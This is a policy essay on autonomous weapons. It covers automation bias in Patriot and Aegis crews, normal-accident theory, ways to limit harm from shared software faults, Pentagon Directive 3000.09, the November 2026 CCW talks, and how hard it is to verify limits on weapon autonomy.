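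In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance in the Iraq war. It found that the system worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles and many friendly aircraft were flying. The board noted that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the war, so even a very rare error was likely to kill someone. It recommended giving operators more control.

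John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for years, also criticised what he saw as unquestioning trust in automation. He argued that people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and that the Army's training relied too much on routine drills. Every crew receives this training, so if they have all learned to trust the same software, adding another crew does not add an independent check against a shared flaw.

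Lauren Kahn and two colleagues at Georgetown University compared the Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024). The Navy has generally left more of the decision to its crews and trained them accordingly. This approach does not guarantee safety either. In 1988 the crew of an Aegis cruiser, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

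#### Experiments on automation bias

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn studied how readily people accept a machine's advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The participants then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers.

People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject the machine's advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those with the most experience. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make automation bias worse. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the experiment is weaker evidence about trained crews.

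A later study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, had a more disturbing result. Participants decided whether targets in briefly shown pictures were enemies or civilians, and whether to fire. A robot then gave advice that was in fact random. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decision 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70% before the advice to about 50% afterwards. These participants were also volunteers in a simulation.

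Human operators can reduce the harm from a shared flaw even if they approve most of the wrong targets. In the earlier example of the first snowfall, 1,000 drones mistook 300 buses for missile launchers. If operators wrongly approved 60% of those targets, the drones would hit 180 buses instead of 300, and perhaps far fewer if the first operators to see their mistake warned the rest. The benefit shrinks as each operator supervises more drones and has less time to check each target. If every drone proposes one target a minute, an operator has 20 seconds for each decision with three drones and six seconds with ten.

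American doctrine anticipates less supervision of this kind. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a revision of its rules for choosing targets. The revision describes a move from systems in which a person starts each action to systems in which AI starts it and people monitor the AI. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the document also accepts that fully autonomous systems may become necessary. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The passage in the document is about the future, so both it and the official's statement could be true.

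### Normal accidents

Better tests and better crews may not prevent some accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed, because the light showed only whether the equipment had sent the order to close it. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling.

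Perrow thought such accidents were unavoidable in the long run in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means that one event follows another too quickly for people to work out what is happening. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

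Nuclear forces have had accidents of this type. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which was connected to alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who tells the story in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the history of American nuclear weapons better than more optimistic theories did.

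Scharre applies the theory to autonomous weapons. He thinks design, testing and training can reduce the risk but never remove it, and that failures in complex systems become inevitable given enough time. A swarm would be complex because its drones react to each other, to the terrain and to an enemy, and it would be tightly coupled if it fired faster than anyone could think.

The main reply comes from researchers who studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin spent years observing aircraft carriers, air traffic controllers and a nuclear power plant. On a carrier, jets land within metres of fuel and bombs on a crowded deck, yet serious accidents are rare. The crews practise constantly, more than one person watches each landing, and even a junior sailor can call it off. Officers praise people who report their own mistakes.

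American submarines are an even better example. From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 of them to causes other than combat. After the *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, the Navy introduced a strict programme of inspection and certification for the parts that keep water out. It has lost one submarine since then, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which had not been fully certified.

"Inevitable" can therefore mean once a year or once a century, and Perrow's theory does not give a rate. The submarine record is strong evidence that a determined organisation can make accidents much rarer. This may be hard to repeat with autonomous weapons, because carrier crews learn from thousands of landings, while an army may use a large swarm for the first time in a real battle. These organisations are also safe mostly because people on the spot notice something odd and step in, and autonomous weapons are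 meant to operate without that intervention.

### Limiting the harm

An army that cannot be sure of preventing a failure can still limit the harm. The simplest way is to restrict how long the weapons operate, how large an area they search and how much ammunition they carry. In an earlier example, 200 faulty drones with six missiles each could make 1,200 wrong attacks if nobody could reach them by radio. With two missiles each, they could make at most 400, whatever the fault and whether or not anyone noticed it. A small search area also helps, because planners can check beforehand how many buses, ambulances or friendly vehicles are in it.

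Such limits must not depend on the part that might fail. A drone that uses satellite navigation to stay inside its area could leave it without warning if the enemy sent false signals, as seems to have happened to the Ukrainian drones that strayed into the Baltic states. A limited supply of missiles or battery power is more dependable, as is a simple timer on a separate chip. These limits also make the weapon less capable, since a drone that has to turn back after 20 minutes cannot wait hours for a hidden missile launcher.

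Staged updates limit how far a new fault can spread. CrowdStrike moved towards them after its 2024 failure. An army might send new software to 10 drones first, then to 100 and then to all 1,000. If the update stopped drones from flying, the army would notice at once in the first group. If it caused a wrong attack on 1 mission in 100, and each of the 10 drones flew five missions, the army would have about a 40% chance of seeing one. Five missions by each of the 100 drones in the second group would raise that chance to over 99%.

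Releasing updates in stages does not protect against an old flaw that is already in every weapon, or a new one that is triggered only by a certain date or an enemy's trick. It also delays good updates. The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day too late in 1991, and a staged release would have taken longer.

Stop commands present a harder choice because they need a working link. If a drone keeps attacking until someone tells it to stop, an enemy who jams the link also prevents anyone from stopping it. The drone could instead attack only while it receives regular permission to continue. But then the enemy could disable the whole fleet by jamming the link, and the drones were made autonomous because of jamming.

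One compromise is to have permission expire after a set time. If it lasted 20 minutes and each of the 200 faulty drones fired every ten minutes, they would make about 400 wrong attacks before they stopped. Commanders could choose a longer time over open sea than near a city. But they might renew the permission if they hadn't noticed the fault by the time it expired.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires many of these measures in American weapons. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request an operator's input. After a software change, testers must check that the weapon's safety features still work. Developers must also show that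 they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures requires new approval. The Deputy Secretary can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent, but the waiver does not cover the separate testing rules.

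Some weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, including operator-supervised defences that protect bases, ships or vehicles from sudden attacks by firing at objects, not people. A Patriot battery guarding a base against missiles would probably be exempt, even though Patriots caused the best-documented accidents.

The directive ties the standard of testing to the harm that a wrong attack could do, so officials could set a stricter standard for a large fleet. But it sets no maximum failure rate, leaving such thresholds to a senior official, and it does not limit how many weapons may run the same software. It also defines minimising failures as reducing them to an acceptable level, not to the lowest possible one.

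The directive's future is uncertain. On 5 June 2026 Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, calls for faster adoption of AI but also for systems that are reliable, robust and controllable. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to have become public by early December, though the Pentagon could have issued one quietly, as it did with its targeting rules. The latest publicly known version dates from 2023, and AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) described it as current in June.

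Written rules also need people to apply them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey that US congressional auditors published in October 2026. They surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. Six had found risks in using their systems in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after its release. The survey concerned a separate set of guidelines on responsible AI, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The office that teaches those guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

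Monitoring is the weakest point to neglect, because a shared flaw often gives small warnings first, as the Patriot's clock error did before Dhahran.

### When people fail together

These remedies are imperfect, but the alternative, an army of people, can also fail together. On the night of 11 July 1943, 144 American transport aircraft carried paratroopers over the Allied fleet off Sicily, not long after German bombers had attacked the ships. One American gun opened fire on the aircraft, and then gunners on other ships and ashore did the same. They shot down 23 of the aircraft, although commanders had told units to expect the transports.

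The gunners had the same fear and poor information, and each took the others' firing as a sign that the aircraft were hostile. Bad intelligence can also lead several units to make the same mistake, as when a headquarters sends them all the same wrong coordinates. Scharre's contrast between soldiers and software is therefore weaker when soldiers can see each other or act on the same orders.

Machines also keep an advantage over soldiers because engineers can correct a whole fleet at once, whereas every new group of recruits has to learn the same lessons again. If a fleet started with ten serious shared flaws, and engineers removed each one after it caused a single failure, the fleet would be free of them after ten failures. By contrast, an army of soldiers might keep repeating its old mistakes for decades.

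This argument works best when early failures are small and someone notices them. With 20 drones carrying one warhead each, a flaw could cause at most 20 wrong attacks before engineers studied it. If an army released 10,000 drones with several missiles each on the first night of a war, the first failure could kill thousands of people before anyone could correct the flaw.

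## Whether states can agree on limits and check them

An army can restrict its own autonomous weapons, but it will hesitate if its enemies might not do the same. A treaty could remove that worry if every major military power joined and each could tell whether the others were obeying. In November 2026, states had their best opportunity so far to start negotiating such a treaty.

### The November 2026 conference

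The 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) review it every five years, and they met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. But the members decide by consensus, so one objection was enough to block such rules.

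Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how delegates got round the veto by talking informally. The United States asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines. According to Antena 3's Romanian summary, *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, diplomats told The Guardian that the Americans, unlike the Russians, were looking for wording everyone could accept.

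Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted a binding treaty. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument", which could be binding or non-binding. Antena 3 lists China among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. However, China has in the past defined autonomous weapons as ones that nobody can switch off once they start, and few real weapons would meet that definition.

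Delegates at the UN talks reached a compromise after some objected to the word "negotiate", as the conference president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Under the final decision, a group of government experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding. Countries that had wanted a treaty softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico.

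According to A News, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding agreement was "still open", while the Red Cross said states had missed an opportunity by not agreeing to negotiate binding rules immediately. Nakamitsu is right that the experts could still produce a treaty, and they now have to write an instrument rather than list what one might contain. But the consensus rule will still apply in 2028, so Russia will be able to block a binding text then, as it blocked negotiations in 2026.

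#### Ways round the consensus rule

Article 8 of the convention offers one possible way round Russia. Any member can propose a new protocol, and the UN must call a negotiating conference if a majority of members agree. Stop Killer Robots (2026) puts that majority at 65. In September, 70 members supported negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), so the votes may already exist. Panama suggested exploring this route. However, Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol the same way they adopted the original convention, by consensus, so Russia might still block any agreement even though it probably could not stop the conference from meeting.

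Supporters could instead negotiate through the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, or among themselves. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert group, warned in The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty. South Africa wants negotiations to start, but in September it cautioned against moving the talks elsewhere because the CCW brings together countries with very different security interests. A treaty made elsewhere could be stronger but would probably lack the countries that make the most advanced weapons.

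### What states had already agreed

The conference started from a set of "elements" for a possible instrument, which the expert group had adopted in early September after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, records In den Bosch's summary of the elements. The elements describe what an autonomous weapon is, affirm that the law of war applies to it, and require enough human judgement and control to comply with that law. They also list ways to reduce risk during a weapon's life and to hold people responsible for its use.

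*Rolling Text* (2025), a December draft from the CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS, gives a definition of autonomous weapons close to the usual one: weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon would still qualify if an operator had set its target parameters beforehand.

The experts removed a good deal from the text to get consensus. Human Rights Watch says that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and that the final text no longer mentions design and development, ethics, predictability or reliability. It also covers only the law of war, while earlier drafts covered all international law. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the references to human control create no new legal standard and do not mean constant direct control. A government could therefore endorse the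 elements and conclude that it doesn't need to change any of its weapons.

Support looks broader in the General Assembly than in Geneva, where only about 100 states backed binding rules. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that set up a UN meeting on autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2025). In October 2026 nearly as many states, 163, voted in its disarmament committee for a more demanding resolution, which called for negotiating an instrument on these weapons. But that resolution is not binding, and an "instrument" need not be a treaty, which helps explain why more states supported it than backed binding rules in Geneva.

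States agreed less about AI in nuclear command systems. A 2025 UN committee resolution on the risks passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Most nuclear-armed states have made some promise to keep nuclear use under human control, but the United States and Russia voted against the resolution.

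Major powers may refuse to endorse even a voluntary declaration. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 countries endorsed a statement on responsible military AI. China, Israel and the United States were among those that refused to sign, according to Hiebert. Hiebert also lists Russia, which is misleading because the organisers had not invited it, as Just Security points out. Kenya will host the next summit in April 2027.

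The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, blamed a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. In a prisoner's dilemma, two rivals would both be better off if both held back, but each gains by going ahead, whatever the other does. If neither can see what the other is doing, a promise to hold back gives little assurance.

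### Why autonomy is hard to verify

A legal drone and a forbidden one could differ by only a single software setting. Both could use the same recognition program, because software that proposes a tank as a target for a pilot to approve has already identified it.

If a treaty let inspectors examine the software and 1% of a country's drones carried a forbidden program, testing 300 drones chosen at random would give inspectors about a 95% chance of finding one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). They could also take a digital fingerprint of the permitted program, a short code that changes if the program does, and compare it on their next visit. These checks would work quite well for a part that takes months to replace, but the owner could install another program the night the inspectors left and remove it before they returned.

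Earlier arms treaties gave their members some warning of cheating, because secretly rebuilding a banned missile would take months or years, and a satellite might spot the missiles or the factory. But a country that broke a promise to limit autonomy in weapons could do so across its whole fleet in hours, probably at the start of a war, when other countries could do little about it.

An honest government also has a good reason to keep inspectors away from its software, since a leak could help an enemy deceive every weapon that runs it.

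The September elements do not solve this problem. American delegates said the experts had run out of time to agree on when and how states should review weapons after modifying them, and France pointed out the same gap. A software update is the most likely way for a piloted drone to become an autonomous weapon, and because every update is a modification, a rule on reviewing modified weapons would cover it.

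### What inspectors could check instead

#### Numbers

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. It allowed each country 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and inspectors could visit bases to check the declared figures. Ukraine makes 700 drones in about 37 minutes, at a rate of 10 million a year. Inspectors could count large underwater drones or uncrewed combat aircraft, but they would miss most small drones, which come from many scattered workshops. A count also wouldn't distinguish piloted drones from autonomous ones, so it could limit how much harm a fleet might do but not show whether people or software choose its targets.

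#### Range

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The United States later accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a missile whose range Russia put at 480 km, and withdrew in 2019. A range limit on drones would cause more disputes of this kind, since a larger battery or a lighter warhead makes the same drone fly farther. The limit would also not cover short-range drones carried close to their targets, such as the 117 that Ukraine hid in trucks near Russian airbases.

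#### Warheads

New START allowed inspectors to use radiation detectors to confirm that an object was not nuclear. Inspectors could check an uncrewed submarine in port the same way. Such inspections would not help with ordinary explosives, because soldiers can fix a grenade to a shop-bought drone in minutes.

#### Records of human approval

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that states keep evidence of the human decision behind each attack. In outline, it could work like this:

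1. The weapon's control system records who approved the attack, when, and what information that person had.
2. The owner keeps the record secret but releases its digital fingerprint at once.
3. If another state later complains about the attack, the owner shows the record to an international body.
4. The body compares it with the fingerprint to check that nobody has altered it since.

This is the only check on the list that directly concerns human control, and it does not require the owner to reveal its software. But it can prove only that someone pressed a button. An officer who spent 20 seconds on a target would leave much the same record as one who studied it carefully. A government could also make an illegal attack without recording it, and a single-use drone usually destroys the evidence on board. Investigators would then depend on wreckage, which is rarely as readable as it was in Zaporizhzhia.

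#### Incident reporting

States could tell each other when a weapon behaves unexpectedly. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies, and officers from both sides met every year to review incidents, even when relations were very bad.

States may be able to agree on something similar for autonomous weapons, since even opponents of a treaty accept some exchange of information. In September the United States proposed that states voluntarily share how they apply the law of war to these weapons, and India proposed discussing best practices. But reports of accidents are more useful than descriptions of procedures, and governments have reason to hide their accidents. They also cannot report accidents they never notice, such as a mistaken attack by a drone that sends back no video.

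Governments have not agreed on any of these measures. At UN talks on military AI in Geneva in 2026, participants considered ideas ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges, but reached no consensus (Arms Control Association, 2026).

### Which proposals fit which dangers

#### Nuclear-armed uncrewed vehicles

NTI proposes a ban on nuclear-armed vehicles that navigate and choose targets by themselves. Such a ban would address the danger of combining autonomy with nuclear weapons. It would also be one of the easier bans to check, because the vehicles would be few and large, and radiation detectors could help confirm that a torpedo in port was not nuclear. But if the ban covered only vehicles that choose their own targets, inspectors would have to examine software. A ban on all nuclear torpedoes would avoid that problem.

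The larger obstacle is that Russia already has Poseidon and has built submarines to carry it. New START did not cover torpedoes, and Russia would presumably want something in return for giving up Poseidon, perhaps limits on American missile defences. A ban would still be worth having for countries that have not started developing such weapons.

#### Distance from nuclear forces

States could agree to keep armed drones away from early-warning radars, missile bases and the waters outside submarine ports. This would reduce the fear of losing a nuclear force to a surprise attack. States could also check compliance without inspecting software, because a country can see a drone near its own radar and doesn't need to know whether a person or software is steering it.

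A 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear installations is a modest precedent. The two countries have exchanged lists of these installations every January since 1992, through several crises. The lists cover sites such as reactors but not missile launchers. Neither country would reveal where its launchers were, because secrecy protects them, as it does submarines at sea. The rule would also be hardest to uphold in a war. Ukraine became interested in the radar at Armavir because of the war, and a peacetime agreement between Washington and Moscow would not have bound Kyiv.

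#### Hotlines for machine incidents

A hotline is meant to reduce the risk of accidental war. If a drone fired in error, the government that owned it could call the other side, explain the mistake and withdraw its other drones. The call would come too late to stop a ten-second fight between swarms, but it could affect what the two governments did afterwards.

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. It did not immediately use the hotline between the two armies to warn Pakistan, and it acknowledged the launch only two days later. It first blamed a technical malfunction, and later dismissed three officers for not following procedures. Pakistan did not retaliate. If the missile had killed people during a crisis, the two-day delay could have been disastrous.

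The other side also has to answer and believe the caller. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Even if the call is answered, a government that had attacked deliberately might claim a malfunction. Visibly grounding every drone of the same type would make the caller's claim more believable, because a deliberate attacker would be reluctant to do that.

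#### Swarms that attack people

The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would most directly limit mass killing by drones. But a program that recognises people is easy to hide and has many peaceful uses, such as finding survivors after an earthquake. Inspectors might notice an unusual stockpile of armed drones, but in a country such as Ukraine, the drones needed to kill 100,000 people could be a small part of ordinary production.

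The current elements are weakest in what seems the most worrying case, where a government uses drones against people it already controls. They deal only with the law of war, so they would not cover a massacre outside an armed conflict. Human rights law would still forbid the killing, but it has no specific rule on owning or developing the weapons.

#### Shared software faults

None of these proposals directly addresses a software flaw that many weapons share. They restrict what a weapon carries, where it goes or what it may attack, and a country could obey all of them while running the same faulty program across its whole fleet. A limit on numbers would reduce the harm from a mass failure but not its likelihood, and a hotline would help only after the failure had begun.

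A treaty on software faults would have to cover testing, variety of software and control over updates, which are the details armies most want to keep secret. The closest provisions in the elements are a list of ways to reduce risk and a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and likely effects. But the final text does not mention reliability, and France listed testing among the subjects that still needed work.

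States need a treaty less for faults that endanger their own soldiers than for faults that mainly threaten other countries. Allies that buy the same software could also warn each other about faults without involving their enemies.

### Blinding lasers and landmines

Campaigners often point out that states have banned weapons before. In 1995 CCW members agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company was already advertising one, and the US Army cancelled a laser weapon of its own at about that time. The ban has no inspections, yet Russia, China and the United States all joined, and no army is known to have used such a laser widely since. The ban shows that the major powers can accept a ban before a weapon spreads, even under the consensus rule that blocked negotiations in 2026. But Antena 3 notes that the convention has produced no new law restricting a weapon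 in the past 30 years.

The comparison with blinding lasers fails mainly because autonomous weapons have more military value. A blinding laser did little that a rifle could not do, so armies gave up almost nothing when they gave up the lasers. They have no equally cheap substitute for drones that can attack despite jamming. Violations would also be harder to detect, because autonomous and piloted drones cause the same wounds, whereas doctors could recognise a pattern of laser injuries.

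The 1997 landmine treaty is a closer match, because landmines were useful and common. When CCW members could agree only on weak restrictions in 1996, Canada invited willing countries to negotiate a full ban on anti-personnel mines outside the CCW. More than 160 joined, though the United States, Russia, China and India did not. Even without them, the treaty evidently saved many lives. Members destroyed tens of millions of mines, and recorded casualties worldwide fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, before new wars pushed them up again.

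The landmine treaty also contains a rule much like the one campaigners want for drones. An army may use a mine that scatters steel fragments if a soldier sets it off after seeing the target, but not if a tripwire does. States accepted this rule even though inspectors in a warehouse could not tell how soldiers would later use the mine. So a ban does not have to be fully verifiable to be worth signing. But states have sometimes broken such bans. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which has no inspections, and then secretly expanded its programme.

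Two differences make the landmine example less encouraging. A banned mine stays in the ground, where it may be found years later, whereas a drone's owner can make it autonomous by changing its software and then change it back. Members of the landmine treaty could also close their mine factories, but a country that gave up autonomous drones would go on making nearly identical piloted ones and could return to autonomous ones whenever it chose.

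Even the landmine ban has weakened under threat. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland accepted it when an invasion seemed unlikely, but have left because they fear a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have to win over countries like these while Russia is using drones against Ukraine and refuses to be bound by one.
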